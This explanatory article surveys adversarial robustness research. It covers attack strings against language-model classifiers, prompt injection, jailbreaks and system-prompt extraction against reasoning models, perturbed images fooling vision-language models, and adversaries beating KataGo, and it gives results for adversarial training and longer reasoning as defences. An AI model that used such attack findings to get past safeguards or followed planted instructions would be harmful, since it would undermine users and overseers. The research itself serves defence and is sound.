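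The researchers turned the models into classifiers and trained each on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and deciding which of two words was longer. The attacks added a short string to each text, chosen either at random or by an automated search, with or without full knowledge of the model.

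Size alone had no consistent effect on how easily models were fooled. On film reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time but the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but these versions had already gone through safety training, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

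Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from more than 90% to less than 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of every size. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, but used more computation overall because each round required more.

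Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, which is better than the typical result with images. However, deciding whether an email is spam is much easier than choosing among 1,000 kinds of object.

### The attacker's costs and the defender's

Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%. If $A$ is that amount and $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training, their results for a model with $N$ parameters lie close to a line,

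$$\log A=a_N+s\log D,$$

with a slope $s$ below 1. Doubling the defender's computation therefore less than doubles the attacker's. With an invented slope of 0.5, the attacker would need only 41% more. At every size tested, an attacker who doubles computation whenever the defender does gains ground.

But the lines for larger models lie higher, so $a_N$ grows with size. If that continued, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a projection, and it has yet to happen at the sizes they tested. The projection is also based on one kind of defence and on attacks that existed at the time. The totals aren't directly comparable either, because the defender trains once, while the attacker has to use compute again for each text but may need only one success.

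### Longer reasoning in text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can vary how much computation they spend on this. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

In one set of tests, a model had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that an attacker controlled. When the attacker's resources were fixed, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests it rose first, probably because a model with very little computation couldn't carry out what the attacker wanted. Longer reasoning also brought the attack's success rate close to zero in most tests with misleading instructions on web pages.

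More reasoning may help a model apply a clear rule, but it made little difference when an automated attacker reworded requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, since the same information can have harmless uses and even people disagree about what counts as a violation.

They also had 40 people, who didn't know how long o1-preview would reason, try to make it break its content rules. The testers needed an average of 11.0 tries to succeed at the lowest of five reasoning-time settings, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When they reused successful prompts at other settings, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. With 80 prompts per setting, that difference is probably real, but the top three settings (21%, 20% and 19%) are too close to tell apart.

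Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. It protected a secret in its instructions about 60% of the time at the lowest limit and 80% at the highest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in OpenAI's tests.

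The result reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. The share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of text that served the attacker fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. Their explanation is simple. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance that a text of $L$ tokens contains one is at least

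$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p=0.0001$, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret has leaked once it appears in visible reasoning, whatever the final answer contains, but a planted instruction that appears there may do no harm if the model then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning removes some of the risk, but Wu and colleagues point out that a model can call outside tools while it reasons, so harmful steps may take effect before it answers.

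### Longer reasoning about pictures

Longer reasoning helps less when the attack is in an image. Zaremba and colleagues found that it made the vision version of o1 more accurate on ordinary and altered images, and generally on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. But McDonald and colleagues found that it lowered the attack success rate on Attack-Bard only from 46% to 39%, after which the rate levelled off.

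They suspected that reasoning can't help much when the encoder has already misrepresented the picture. To test this, they asked several models to classify the Attack-Bard pictures directly and then with step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Original pictures, direct / with reasoning | Altered pictures, direct / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original encoder | 69.5% / 82.0% | 38.0% / 44.5% |
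| LLaVA, FARE encoder trained at 2/255 | 61.5% / 71.0% | 56.0% / 65.5% |
| LLaVA, Double Visual Defense at 8/255 | 62.0% / 72.5% | 62.0% / 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% / 68.5% | 27.0% / 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% / 67.5% | 13.0% / 18.0% |

(The LLaVA models chose among 30 classes and the other two among 1,000, so the two groups aren't comparable with each other.)

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that reasoning brought statistically significant gains on altered pictures only for the two robust models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gain was 6.5 points with the original encoder and 9.5 with the FARE encoder, a difference of six pictures out of 200. The encoder's own effect is clearer in the table, where LLaVA with the FARE encoder did better without reasoning than ordinary LLaVA did with it.

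An experiment with full-knowledge attacks shows a larger difference. McDonald and colleagues asked about the shape, colour or texture of an object and measured how many attack steps it took to force a wrong answer. They then added a sentence giving the correct answer to the prompt, told the model to trust the text over the picture, and repeated the sentence up to five times. At a limit of 64/255, the number of steps rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the Double Visual Defense model. The test covered only four pictures and used repetition rather than reasoning, but it shows that a written instruction can lose nearly all its effect once an attack has disrupted the encoder's output.

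McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Reasoning for thousands of tokens made the model significantly more accurate on altered pictures, but only after they had retrained its encoder to withstand attacks. With the robust encoder, the insect's snout came up 28 times in the model's reasoning about one picture of a weevil. With the original encoder, the reasoning described the snout as absent, and the model's answer was wrong.

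### Go

Go should be an easier case, because the best programs play far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a convolutional network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search per move can vary and is counted in visits. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In 2023, Tony Wang and others trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo misjudged and then lost.

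Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this attack:

- KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training.
- The researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo.
- They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch by having it play against itself.

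They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Program | Losses to earlier adversaries | Losses to newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | – | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, added positions | None to the original adversary | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, more added positions | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | A few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
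| Vision transformer | 2.5% to the original adversary, at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Adversarial training stopped the known attacks on KataGo and made new ones harder, but not impossible. Most of the new adversaries still used rings of stones, but changed the ring's size or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle. One adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

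Convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, because the transformer failed too. A convolutional network might process a ring piece by piece and miss its overall shape, but attention connects distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never reach the positions that expose an error both copies make. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. Their transformer reached the level of top human players but was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search.

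More search, Go's version of longer reasoning, helped against some adversaries. One of them beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Training the adversary from the ninth round took 26% as much computation as training the program it attacked, and training the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits took less than 5%. But the program's total includes the computation KataGo needed to learn Go. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes much less computation than finding enough different attacks to train on.

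### Common patterns, and what is special about images

In all these systems, adversarial training works best against attacks close to the ones it used. Howe and colleagues trained language models against adversarial strings placed at the end of a text. Larger models also resisted strings placed nine tenths of the way through, smaller models resisted these less well, and none reliably resisted strings at the beginning. LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained against image perturbations of up to 4/255 never produced the attacker's sentence at that limit, but it did in 65% of cases at 16/255, compared with 3.3% for the Double Visual Defense model, which was trained at 8/255.

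Without adversarial training, a large model can be as easy to fool as a small one, but larger models also benefit more from this training. Larger language models learned to resist attacks from fewer examples, and larger image networks also gained robustness in the scaling experiments on CIFAR-10.

The idea that many tiny changes add up best explains failures on images, where an attacker can adjust more than 100,000 values at once. The strongest attack on the language models changed only ten tokens, and the Go adversaries made ordinary moves. Those failures must have other causes, such as situations that training rarely or never covered. So a robust accuracy of 60% at 4/255 can't be compared with a win rate in Go or with a language model's refusals.

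Adversarial training also seems to reduce ordinary accuracy more for image models. It usually left the text classifiers as accurate as before, and Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict in Go between playing well and being hard to exploit. There may be such a conflict in image recognition because adversarial training stops models from using faint but predictive patterns.
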